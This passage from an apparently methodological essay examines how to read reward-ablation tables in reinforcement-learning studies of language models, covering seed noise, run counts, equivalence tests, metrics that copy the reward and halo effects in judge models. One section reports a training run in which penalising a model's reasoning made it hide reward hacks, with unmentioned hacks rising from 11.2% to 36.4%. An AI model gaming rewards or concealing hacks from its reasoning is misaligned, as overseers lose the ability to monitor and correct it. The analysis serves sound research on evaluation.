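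Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to their training set-up, in which a small change to the reward weights could disrupt a run. They sampled only two answers per prompt. Because GRPO divides by the group's spread, two answers get practically the same advantages whether their rewards differ by 3 points or by 0.01. If both answers are correct, a trivial difference in their channel scores affects the model as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Changing one reward weight can switch which answer scores higher in many of these close pairs.

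This probably made the runs erratic, but it doesn't fully explain the results. Independent bad luck would have scattered the ablated runs, but they all finished within 3 points of each other, about 10 points below the other two models. That looks more like a problem the ablated runs shared. Repeating each run with new seeds would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues didn't do this for GSM8K.

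Instead they reran the ablation on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They also corrected the template that formats the prompts, sampled four answers per prompt, and trained for 30 steps. On 100 test questions the results were:

| Training run | Exactly correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Full run | 19 |
| Plain GRPO, no channels | 18 |
| Without logic | 18 |
| Without document support | 20 |
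| Without matched confidence | 18 |
| Without new information | 20 |
| Without agreement among sources | 19 |
| Without sensitivity to meaning | 18 |
| Without avoidance of padding | 20 |

Each question is worth one point, so no ablated run differs from the full run by more than one question, and every McNemar test gives p = 1.0. The large drops no longer appear, which removes the evidence that each channel matters.

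The rerun doesn't show that the channels are useless, either. It changed the dataset, template, group size and amount of training at once, and it still used one seed. Even the full run and plain GRPO finished only a point apart, so 30 steps may have been too few for any of these rewards to make a difference. Zhang and colleagues say they still need full-length runs with several seeds.

### How large is seed noise?

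Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured seed noise in models they had trained to reason in Greek. The training was supervised, so the figures don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. They trained one recipe three times on a model with 36 billion parameters, changing only the seed:

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line | Greek share of reasoning | Words of reasoning |
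|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 1.00 | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 1.00 | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 1.00 | 152 |

The average score has a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the question error for a benchmark of this size at ±3.4 points, so reporting only the question error would leave out the larger source of error. The range also exceeded every data or recipe effect they had measured until then, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

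Only the seed changed in the middle row, but the logic score fell by about 20 points while the language and length of the reasoning hardly changed. If the row were labelled "without the logic term", it would pass for a selective ablation result. Noise can produce this pattern because some metrics are much more sensitive to it than others. The logic test has three possible answers, true, false and unknown, and the score averages the model's success on each. In one of the recipes, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model started answering "unknown" instead. The language measure was steady partly because it was already at its maximum.

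Other studies found much less variation. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to click on the right part of a screenshot. Three GRPO runs with different seeds differed by at most 0.9 points on any of the three tests compared. All three runs started from the same checkpoint, so this figure excludes any variation from the earlier supervised stage. An ablation that repeats the warm-up for every row, as in the chart study, would include variation from both stages.

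*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports three GRPO runs whose average scores on six mathematics benchmarks ranged from 49.5 to 50.2, and three runs of a version of PPO that ranged from 50.4 to 51.2. Scores on single benchmarks varied more, with the GRPO runs ranging from 24.2 to 26.5 on AIME 2024. Ablation tables usually assign one metric to each reward term, so the single-benchmark spread is the better guide to their noise.

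Even a small effect can be convincing when seed noise is low. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant called VEPO on three shared seeds. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VEPO was ahead by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, and the standard deviation between seeds was about half a point for each method. The three gains are closer together than they would normally be if the paired runs were unrelated. Sharing a seed may therefore have given the paired runs something in common, perhaps the order of the training questions, although three pairs are too few to be sure.

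Seed noise has no standard figure, so researchers have to measure it for their own recipe and metrics. Three runs give only a rough estimate. For the Greek study, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Researchers can improve the estimate by pooling the variation within every row of the ablation, if the recipes are about equally noisy.

### How many runs does a drop need?

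If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the size of the drop, the number of runs needed for each recipe is roughly

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/δ)² ≈ 16(σ/δ)².

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size δ if it is real. In *What Broke & Why*, σ is about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point drop takes 16 runs per recipe, a 3-point drop takes 44 and a 2-point drop takes 99. Halving the drop quadruples the number of runs needed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted a 90% chance of detection, which required about 11 runs per recipe for their largest effect and 40 for an effect half that size, more than they could do in either case.

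The captioning study's 7.3-point drop on CapArena is a smaller case. The two scores that appear to come from its full recipe have a standard deviation of about 5, which makes n about 8. Two runs give a very poor estimate of σ, so this value of n is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The formula also assumes that scores scatter evenly around their average. The Greek results look more like two normal runs and one partial collapse. If a third of runs collapsed like this, an ablation with four terms and one run per row would have an 80% chance of at least one collapsed row, and the term missing from that row would look important.

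### A table is many comparisons at once

An ablation table with four reward terms and four metrics contains 16 differences. If no term had any effect and researchers tested each difference with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, assuming the tests were independent. Chandra and Ng's ablation has ten removals, six scenarios and two measures, which makes 120 differences. If none of the removals had any effect, about six of these tests would be false alarms. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests.

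The differences in an ablation table are not independent, because every row is compared with the same full run. If that run scored 5 points above its recipe's average, all the ablated runs would appear to have lost 5 points, and every term would seem to help. Training several full runs and keeping the best one makes this more likely. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix this if the tests ignore seed error. The full run needs repeats too, and an extra one helps more than an extra run in any single row because every comparison depends on the full run.

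### Showing that nothing else changed

A selectivity claim requires off-target changes to be close to zero, and a non-significant result doesn't establish that they are. The HotpotQA ablation had p = 1.0 in every row, but a test with 100 questions and one seed could easily have missed an effect of several points.

The right way to show that a change is negligible is an equivalence test. Researchers first choose a margin m, the largest change they would regard as negligible. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −m and +m. This is the same as running two one-sided tests (TOST) at the 5% level, one against a fall of m or more and one against a rise of m or more. If the interval is too wide to fit between −m and +m, the result is undecided.

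Whether two results count as equivalent depends heavily on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language-model designs by their loss, a measure of prediction error. Five pairs count as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten do with a margin of 0.03. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on English and Korean puzzles. Four models had a statistically detectable difference between the languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, so their scores in the two languages still counted as equivalent under the margin of 10. Whether a 4.8-point change is negligible depends on how the model is used and can't be determined statistically.

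Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on tool-calling models, reports five differences that all fall within ±7 points, but it says the margin was chosen after the main results and calls the analysis exploratory. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) fixes its margin in advance, at about the standard deviation between seeds. Fixing the margin in advance prevents researchers from tailoring it to the results, but tying it to seed variation gives a noisier experiment a wider margin. A safer basis is the smallest change that would matter to someone using the model, and the second study argues that its margin also meets this standard.

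If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence takes about 17(σ/m)² runs per recipe. The table compares this with the number needed to detect a drop:

| Standard deviation between seeds | Detect a 30-point drop | Detect a 5-point drop | Show a change is within ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 points | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| 5 points | 1 | 16 | 107 |

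The smallest entries are too optimistic in practice because nobody can estimate σ from one run, but two or three runs would usually be enough in those cases. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) illustrates how much the metric matters by comparing language models trained for one and two million steps, with five runs of each. On two benchmarks, the models counted as equivalent within a margin of 2 points, but not 1. On a third, the interval was 11 points wide, so the result was inconclusive.

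A selectivity claim also needs every off-target change to pass, and a table with four terms has 12 of them. Even if the terms were perfectly selective and each change had an independent 80% chance of passing, all 12 would pass only about 7% of the time. Claiming selectivity for the whole table therefore takes more runs than the number shown in the last column.

Seed noise is a much weaker objection to a very large drop than to the small changes around it. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points and each row comes from one run, the difference between two rows has a standard error of 7.1 points. The smallest targeted drop in Duan and colleagues' chart study, 28.1 points, would be about four standard errors from zero. An off-target change of less than one point would have a 95% interval of about ±14 points.

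## What if the metric is a copy of the reward?

Some targeted drops are far too large to be noise, but even a real drop may show very little about what a model has learned. The clearest case is a mirroring metric, which uses the same or nearly the same function as a reward term. Training on the term directly raises the metric, so removing the term lowers it under almost any account of what the model learned.

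Suppose developers reward politeness by counting phrases such as "please" and "thank you", then use the same count to measure politeness. The model may have become more considerate in general, or it may have learned to add "thank you" to every answer or to produce whatever the grader seems to count. In all three cases, the count would be higher with the reward than without it.

### Why the drop is nearly guaranteed

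For a model that maximises its reward perfectly, the direction of the change follows from arithmetic alone. Let r_k(P) be policy P's average score on term k, let w_k be that term's positive weight, and let Q(P) be the weighted total of P's other scores. Call the best policy for the full reward A, and the best policy for the reward without term k B. Because A is best for the full reward,

w_k r_k(A) + Q(A) ≥ w_k r_k(B) + Q(B).

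Because B is best for the remaining terms, Q(B) ≥ Q(A). If B also scored higher on term k, it would beat A on the full reward, which contradicts the first inequality. So r_k(A) ≥ r_k(B), and removing a term can never raise the score on that term. The proof assumes nothing about the model's internals, so it holds whether the model has a separate mechanism for each behaviour or a single shared mechanism for all of them.

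Since Q(B) ≥ Q(A), the weighted total of the kept scores (the other columns of the table) can't fall. One of them may drop if another rises enough, but training still rewards them all, so we should expect them not to fall much. A table of mirroring metrics can therefore look selective simply because the developers stopped rewarding one score and kept rewarding the others.

Real training only approximates this because it stops before reaching the best policy, researchers test on new prompts, and methods such as GRPO rescale the rewards. Still, if training worked at all, removing a reward is almost certain to cause a targeted drop in the metric that copies it.

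A likelihood ratio shows that such a drop is weak evidence about structure. The ratio is the probability of the drop if the behaviours have separate mechanisms, divided by its probability if they don't. If these probabilities are 0.98 and 0.95, the ratio is about 1.03, which raises a 50% prior probability of separate mechanisms to 50.8%. The numbers are illustrative, but any two probabilities near 1 have a ratio near 1. The absence of a drop would be much more informative, because it would suggest that the model never learned from the term or that the other terms already produced the behaviour.

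### The chart study's metrics are its rewards

In the chart-copying study, the four scores in the ablation table are the four reward terms, computed by the same code. Duan and colleagues compute the semantic score from the spelling and position of matched text, the layout score from the number of edits needed to turn one arrangement into the other, and the style score from texture statistics produced by an image-recognition network.

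The test charts were new to the model, and Duan and colleagues removed 154 training images because they looked too much like charts in ChartMimic. The results therefore show that the effects carry over to new charts, but the scorer is still not independent of the reward. If the style score falls, the model may be neglecting fonts and gridlines, or it may be changing something else that affects the texture statistics.

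Duan and colleagues weighted the terms equally, so the inequality implies that removing one term should not lower the total of the three kept scores in this table. That total rose by 2.8 points without the semantic term. It fell by 0.7 without the style term and by 0.9 without the colour term, both close to no change, but by 12.4 without the layout term. A perfect optimiser would not have lost those points, so the withdrawal of a reward can't fully explain the layout result. Incomplete training or chance could be responsible, as could a link between layout and the other scores, either in the model or in the pipeline that computes all four. Only the layout result might be evidence about structure, since the other three are roughly what the rewards alone would predict.

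The table does include one measure from outside the reward, the overall visual score. Duan and colleagues produce this kind of score with judge models such as GPT-4o, which compare the images without the reward pipeline. The overall score fell by more than 10 points in every ablated run, which is good evidence, at least for the largest drops, that the removals caused damage a separate judge could detect. But a single score can't support a claim of selectivity, which would require the judge to rate text, layout, style and colour separately for each ablated model.

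Duan and colleagues also compared their reward with human judgement on 200 charts. On simple charts the rank correlation was 0.724, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.712. On complex charts it was 0.458, compared with 0.321 for GPT-4o. This supports the combined reward as a rough measure of quality. But they don't give a correlation for each of the four scores, so we can't tell whether people judging only style would agree with the style score.

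### A penalty that changed the words and not the behaviour

A mirroring metric can also improve while the behaviour it is meant to measure gets worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The case comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

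Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who used the hacking-related terms as the metric would have concluded that the penalty was working.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. So even open hacking may have changed much less than the vocabulary did.

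Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is close to an ablation of the accidental penalty, and the vocabulary metric would show a clear effect, since mentions fell only when the penalty was present. With one run per condition, seed noise could explain some of the difference. But even if the effect is real, it is an effect on how the model wrote about hacking, and an auditor who read it as evidence of a learned aversion to shortcuts would be wrong. Dragan and Popa use the case to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

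### Optimising until the score stops meaning much

The gap between a score and its purpose can widen as training continues. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and often explain it by Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the stand-in's score with

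d(α − β log d),

where d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence) and α and β are fitted constants. With positive constants, this curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

An ablation could also be misleading if the run has gone well past the peak, because removing the over-optimised term would still lower the mirroring metric but might improve the behaviour the term was meant to encourage.

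Later work suggests that the timing depends heavily on the scorer. When Duan and colleagues replaced their pipeline with an 8-billion-parameter judge model as the source of reward, the reward quickly rose to nearly its maximum while the evaluation scores stayed low and flat. This model scored 72.3 on ChartMimic, compared with 81.5 for the model trained on the original pipeline. They also trained with the original pipeline for 2,000 steps, twice the usual length, and used GPT-4o to score the results independently. The reward and the GPT-4o scores rose together, with only a slight dip from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500.

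Duan and colleagues report that check only for the full reward, not for any of the ablated models. A reward with a term missing may be easier to exploit, because the missing term might have penalised the exploit.

*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how one part of a combined reward for video generation can rise at the expense of another. For example, flicker and camera shake can raise a motion score while making the video look worse. The paper adds that a reward model can do well in an offline test and still fail once a model trains against it. A good correlation with human ratings before training is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the reward model will remain reliable during training.

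Their main comparison uses a separate endpoint. They trained a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters using DanceGRPO, an existing method, on scores from VideoAlign, which rates visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. They then evaluated it on VBench, a benchmark with its own measures of sixteen aspects of a video. The total score was 79.58 before training and 79.46 after it. Image quality fell from 67.65 to 66.61 and aesthetic quality from 60.92 to 58.99, even though VideoAlign rates visual quality. The score for depicting the right scene rose from 22.38 to 25.79. Most of these changes are small enough that seed noise might explain them, but they give little sign of a general improvement.

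Li and colleagues do better with their own method, which shifts weight away from reward terms that no longer separate good samples from bad. It reached a total of 79.84 with VideoAlign as the scorer and 80.56 with a 72-billion-parameter judge model. However, for their ablations, which are meant to show what each component does, they use three VideoAlign scores and one separate rating of aesthetics. So for any ablated model trained on VideoAlign, three of the four measures are copies of the reward.

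### Degrees of copying

A metric can be more or less independent of the reward. The table uses the example of a politeness reward from a judge model with a written rubric.

| Relation of metric to reward | Example | What could lower the score without a general loss of politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Same function | The same judge scores answers to new prompts | Quirks of that judge |
| Same rubric, another judge | A different model or a person applies the rubric | Flaws in the rubric, or errors that both judges make |
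| Same construct, another method | People who receive the answers say whether they felt respected | Habits that appear only on prompts like those in training |
| Behaviour in a new setting | The model has to deliver bad news in a long conversation | A general loss of skill in that setting |

With each step down the table, a drop is less certain to occur, so it is more informative when it does. A missing drop also becomes harder to interpret, because the model may have learned exactly what the developers rewarded without carrying it over to what the metric measures.

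A selectivity claim needs metrics that are separate from the reward terms and also matched to them. Abdelaziz and colleagues' outside benchmarks meet only the first condition, and the chart study's four scores meet only the second. Mendi and Bent came closer to meeting both. Their faithfulness bonus depended on cutting the model's reasoning short, and their test measured the same construct with a related method, replacing the reasoning with filler text.

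### An unlearning study with a separate audit

The difference that a separate measure can make is clearest in work on unlearning, which means training a model to stop revealing particular knowledge. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, used GRPO to make models withhold facts about a chosen target. They wanted a model that still gave a useful, broader answer to a nearby question and didn't simply refuse. They compared four rewards:

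- a word-list reward, for leaving out listed words and phrases about the target
- an anti-refusal reward, which adds pressure against refusing to the word-list reward
- a rubric reward, in which a judge model favours broad, useful answers that reveal nothing about the target
- a refusal reward, for answers that an automatic detector classifies as refusals.

After training, they audited the models on held-out prompts with a judge that was not used in the rewards. The judge could give one answer several labels, including one for revealing the target's information in any wording and another for refusing or avoiding the topic.

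The word-list reward is the anti-refusal reward with one part missing, so comparing the two amounts to a leave-one-out ablation with an independent metric. The table shows median percentages of audited answers across ten targets, for models that started with a short supervised warm-up.

| Model size (parameters) | Refused or avoided: with anti-refusal pressure | Without it | Revealed information: with anti-refusal pressure | Without it |
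|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 98.3 | 57.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 99.2 | 30.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 billion | 32.5 | 73.3 | 45.0 | 32.5 |
| 7 billion | 45.8 | 18.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |

In the three smaller models, removing the pressure against refusal made refusal and avoidance much more common, as expected, but in the largest model it made them less common. The results for individual targets vary widely, so this reversal may be chance, but a perfect optimiser could never produce it on a metric that mirrors the reward. One possible explanation is that the audit counts topic avoidance as well as outright refusal, and a model can satisfy a refusal detector while still avoiding the question. Balbastre and colleagues observed this in some models trained without the warm-up, which produced general remarks about AI policy that the training classifier accepted as non-refusals but the audit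 judge did not.

The word-list rows also show that one reward can lead to quite different behaviour. The smallest model avoided the forbidden words by refusing almost everything. The 7-billion-parameter model gave broad, helpful answers 95.8% of the time but revealed the information in half of its answers. A model can reveal the information without using the listed words by using aliases or paraphrases, so a metric that only searched for those words could score both models well.

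A separate benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Balbastre and colleagues also ran RWKU, an established unlearning benchmark whose forget score measures how much target knowledge still appears in the answers. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the score improved under all four rewards, with gains of 0.316 for the word-list reward and 0.261 for the refusal reward. In the audit, the model trained on the refusal reward gave a broad, helpful answer only 6.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the word-list reward and 98.3% for the rubric reward. The forget score is independent of the rewards, but it wasn't designed to distinguish a model that answers more generally from one that refuses.

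The rubric reward did best in the audit at every model size, combining broad answers with very little leakage. That advantage deserves some caution, because its training judge and the audit judge score much the same qualities. The audit is a more independent check on the word-list reward, which measures leakage by a different method, and this matters when researchers use the audit to rank the two rewards.

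### What mirroring metrics are good for

Researchers who report mirroring metrics can reply that they only wanted to know whether each reward term was working, and a copy is the right metric for that. A coding error might set a term to a constant, or a larger term might outweigh it. A term's weight can also be too small to matter, as Liu and colleagues found when they halved their length weight. A mirroring metric catches all of these problems, while a measure less like the reward could miss them or confuse them with a failure to generalise.

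A metric that copies the reward can also show that the model had no chance to learn. GRPO can reinforce a behaviour only if the model sometimes produces it. Without the supervised warm-up, Balbastre and colleagues' rubric reward produced a successful training run for only five targets with the smallest model, two with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one with the 3-billion-parameter model and none with the largest. Auditing what the rubric taught in the failed runs would be pointless, because the model had barely responded to it.

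The two kinds of metric are most useful together. If removing a term lowers the copy but not a well-matched held-out measure, the term probably taught the model something narrower than its name suggests. If removing it lowers both, that is evidence that the term affected the behaviour itself, at least in the settings the held-out measure covers.

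## What if one scorer produces several of the scores?

Several columns of an ablation table may come from the same scorer, such as a judge model that fills in a whole rubric or a program that computes several scores from one analysis of the output. These scores can change together even when only one behaviour changed, or separately even when the model has only one behaviour that could change. Both errors can occur even if the scorer wasn't used in training, so choosing a metric that doesn't copy the reward doesn't prevent them.

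### A general impression leaks into every score

In the halo effect, a rater's overall impression influences their ratings of separate qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. In one of his examples, ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63, far more than seemed reasonable. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) repeats this example.

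A simple model of a judge's score for behaviour j is

score_j = behaviour_j + shared impression + error_j.

Suppose a judge rates answers for politeness, accuracy, brevity and clarity. Removing the politeness reward makes the model 10 points less polite and changes nothing else. If the ruder answers also lower the judge's general impression by 3 points, the table will look like this:

| | Politeness | Accuracy | Brevity | Clarity |
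|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real change in behaviour | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in the judge's score | −13 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

A reader who saw only the second row would probably conclude that politeness is coupled to the other three behaviours. Running more seeds wouldn't help, because it would only measure the −3 more precisely.

The judge's row can't distinguish the two explanations because it contains four numbers and there are five unknowns: the four changes in behaviour and the change in impression. Real falls of 13, 3, 3 and 3 with no halo would produce the same row. However, if the impression affects every score equally, it cancels when we subtract one column from another. Politeness fell by 10 points more than accuracy under either explanation. A single judge can therefore show that a reward term affected its target more than the other behaviours, but not that it left the others unchanged,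 which a selectivity claim requires.

Halo also matters if the same judge supplies the rewards. With four equally weighted terms, making an answer 10 points more polite raises the politeness score by 13 and each of the other three by 3, for a total of 22. Deleting the politeness term leaves 9 of those points, so about 41% of the incentive to be polite remains. The model may stay fairly polite, and researchers could wrongly conclude that rewarding politeness makes little difference.

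### One behaviour under several names

A rubric can also give one behaviour several scores. Suppose a model has learned to find a source for a claim and cite it, and the rubric scores this separately in the introduction, the body and the conclusion. Each score is 80 in the full run. When researchers remove the reward for citations in introductions, the model stops citing there, so that score falls to 50 and the other two stay at 80. Removing the reward for either the body or the conclusion likewise lowers only that section's score to 50.

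The model has one citation skill and has learned where using it earns a reward, but the resulting table shows three clean targeted drops, as if the model had learned three separate dimensions. If the rubric had divided the answer into six parts, the same skill would have produced six apparent dimensions. Citing in introductions may be a separate habit even if the skill is shared, but the number of habits then depends on how someone wrote the rubric, so the table is weak evidence about how the model itself is organised.

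Rubric criteria can also overlap. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) counts a criterion as redundant if removing it would change how many points an answer gets but not what the rubric evaluates. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria during training. If r criteria repeat one requirement and each drops out independently with probability f, the requirement disappears entirely with probability f^r, which is 0.8% for three copies and f = 20%. A leave-one-out ablation would remove only one copy at a time and never the whole requirement, so each copy might look unimportant. *Rubric Dropout* suggests grouping similar criteria and dropping the whole group, and researchers could do the same in an ablation.

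Scores on supposedly distinct criteria are often correlated. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria had correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 across 210 attempts, and the paper concludes that the criteria probably measure two or three underlying factors. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed GPT-4o's ratings on five criteria and found that correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on a single "quality" factor, while safety and conciseness hardly did. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), one fitted quality score explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between verdicts on pairs of criteria.

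We can't tell from these figures how much of the overlap comes from the judge. Good answers are often good in several ways at once, so even a perfect judge would give correlated scores.

### Layout, style and colour in the chart study

A shared scorer could explain one result in the chart-copying study by Duan and colleagues. Removing the layout reward also lowered the style score by 5.8 points and the colour score by 6.0, but removing the style or colour reward lowered the layout score by less than half a point.

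The way the scores are computed could produce this one-way effect. The pipeline divides each chart into panels, extracts the text with character recognition, and identifies bars, lines and other marks with an image-segmentation model. It then matches the panels and elements of the copy to those of the original. For the semantic and style scores, it compares only matched panels, and for the colour score, it compares only marks that the layout step has matched.

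The formula for colour is

S_colour = (1/|M|) Σ (1 − ‖c_u − c_v‖/ΔE_max),

where M is the set of matched pairs, c_u and c_v are the main colours of the two marks in a pair, and ΔE_max is the largest possible colour difference. Suppose a copy has the right red bar and the right blue bar but in each other's places. If the layout step pairs them by position, it will compare red with blue twice, and the colour score will fall although both colours are correct. Marks without a match drop out of the average, which can move the score either way. By contrast, the definition of the layout score doesn't mention colour or texture, so a badly coloured chart can still get full marks for layout.

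Duan and colleagues tested how errors in reading a chart affect the scores by adding artificial errors to 200 annotated examples. Converted to points out of 100, three of the results were:

| Artificial error | Semantic | Layout | Style | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt 10% of the text | −10 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop 10% of the visual marks | 0 | −8 | −1 | −7 |
| Shift panel boundaries by 5% | −2 | −6 | −5 | −3 |

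They write that local errors stay within their own modules, but dropping visual marks lowered the layout and colour scores almost equally. Shifting the panel boundaries lowered all four scores.

We can use these figures to check whether faulty matching could account for the size of the ablation's effects. If the effects are additive, a boundary shift slightly larger than the one tested, plus about 40% of the tested loss of marks, would produce the full drops in style and colour. The same combination would lower the semantic score by about 2 points, but in the ablation that score fell by 0.6. The fit is therefore imperfect, but fairly modest matching errors would be enough to produce the drops in style and colour.

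That leaves at least four explanations for the layout row:

- The ablated model uses style and colour as well as before, but the pipeline compares the wrong panels and marks.
- The same mismatches happened during training, which made the style and colour rewards less reliable, so the model learned those behaviours less well.
- Placing marks correctly and drawing them correctly depend on some of the same abilities in the model.
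- The row comes from an unlucky run.

The scores after the warm-up narrow this down only a little. The model without the layout reward was already 5.7 points behind on style and 5.0 behind on colour by then, so reinforcement learning did not create most of the gap. But the warm-up chose its examples with the same pipeline, and reinforcement learning started from the resulting model, so the two stages aren't independent evidence.

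Researchers could test this directly by having people match the panels and marks by hand in charts from the full and ablated models, then recomputing the style and colour scores. If the gaps disappeared, the pipeline's matching would have caused them. If they remained, the ablated model would really be worse at style and colour, and researchers would still need to find out whether unreliable rewards were the cause.

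### Several behaviours, each measured in several ways

Psychologists have a standard design for separating a trait from the method used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske call every test a "trait-method unit" because its score reflects both. They recommend measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Separate raters can count as separate methods.

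The matrix tests two kinds of validity. Convergent validity means that different methods agree about the same trait. Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't correlate too highly with measures of other traits. Campbell and Fiske look for four things:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods correlate clearly above zero.
- Those correlations are higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods.
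- They are also higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits relate to one another in a similar pattern whichever method is used.

The first is evidence of convergent validity and the rest concern discriminant validity. One of their examples, from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, fails badly. Schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and the four ratings correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. But each rating correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. Someone with only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that courteous children are usually honest.

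A reward ablation can use the same design with changes in scores instead of correlations. The table continues the invented politeness example, with a second measure for each behaviour and a run that removes the accuracy reward:

| Removed term | Politeness: judge | Politeness: ratings by recipients | Accuracy: judge | Accuracy: answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | −13 | −10 | −3 | 0 |
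| Accuracy | −3 | 0 | −13 | −10 |

The two measures agree on the targeted drops. The off-target drops of 3 points appear only in the judge's scores, which suggests a halo effect. If accuracy had also fallen by 3 points on the answer key, the politeness reward would really have been helping accuracy.

The second method needs to be free of halo, and a second judge may not be. Suppose both judges report a 3-point fall in accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen by 3 points, or it may have stayed the same while both judges' general impressions fell by 3. The scores would be the same in either case, however many judges shared the impression. Scoring against an answer key doesn't involve a general impression, so it can separate the two cases. Campbell and Fiske recognise that methods are seldom fully independent, and say researchers may in practice have to settle for evidence of relative validity.

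### How much halo do judge models have?

The size of the problem depends heavily on how one measures it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, preregistered an analysis plan and had 12 judge models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each judge gave five sub-scores in one call. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation that remained between a judge's sub-scores after a statistical model accounted for essay quality and the judge's strictness.

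The judges averaged 0.264, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. The comparison group, trained people who had scored two sets of English essays, averaged 0.148. The difference narrowly exceeded the margin of 0.10 in the registered plan, so judge models appeared to have more halo than people.

But the judges and people had scored different essays with different rubrics. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays too, on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed everyone together:

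| English essays | Judge models, range | Judge models, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This reversed the result, and most judges now showed less halo than both human raters. The human scores hadn't changed, but their halo values rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 because the new analysis included the judges. Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved and points out that the second check came only after the first result was known. For an ablation, the presence of halo in both groups matters more than which group has more, so replacing the judge with a person who fills in the same rubric wouldn't remove the problem.

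A judge can also miss a change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They made small edits to the claims, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't change it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should.

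Insensitivity like this can make coupled behaviours look separate. If removing a politeness reward caused 30 more claims in every 100 to overreach, such a judge might notice only about 10, so the off-target change would look small. The judges were also about 12 percentage points more likely to notice a claim that covered more situations ("in all basins" instead of "in this basin") than one that sounded more certain. Two behaviours could therefore change equally but produce quite different drops in score.

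### Do 19 labelled scores measure 19 things?

Some reward models produce a separate labelled score for each quality. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced a well-known one, ArmoRM, which has 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The labels alone don't show that these scores measure 19 different things, even though it would be natural to use them as 19 reward terms or metrics.

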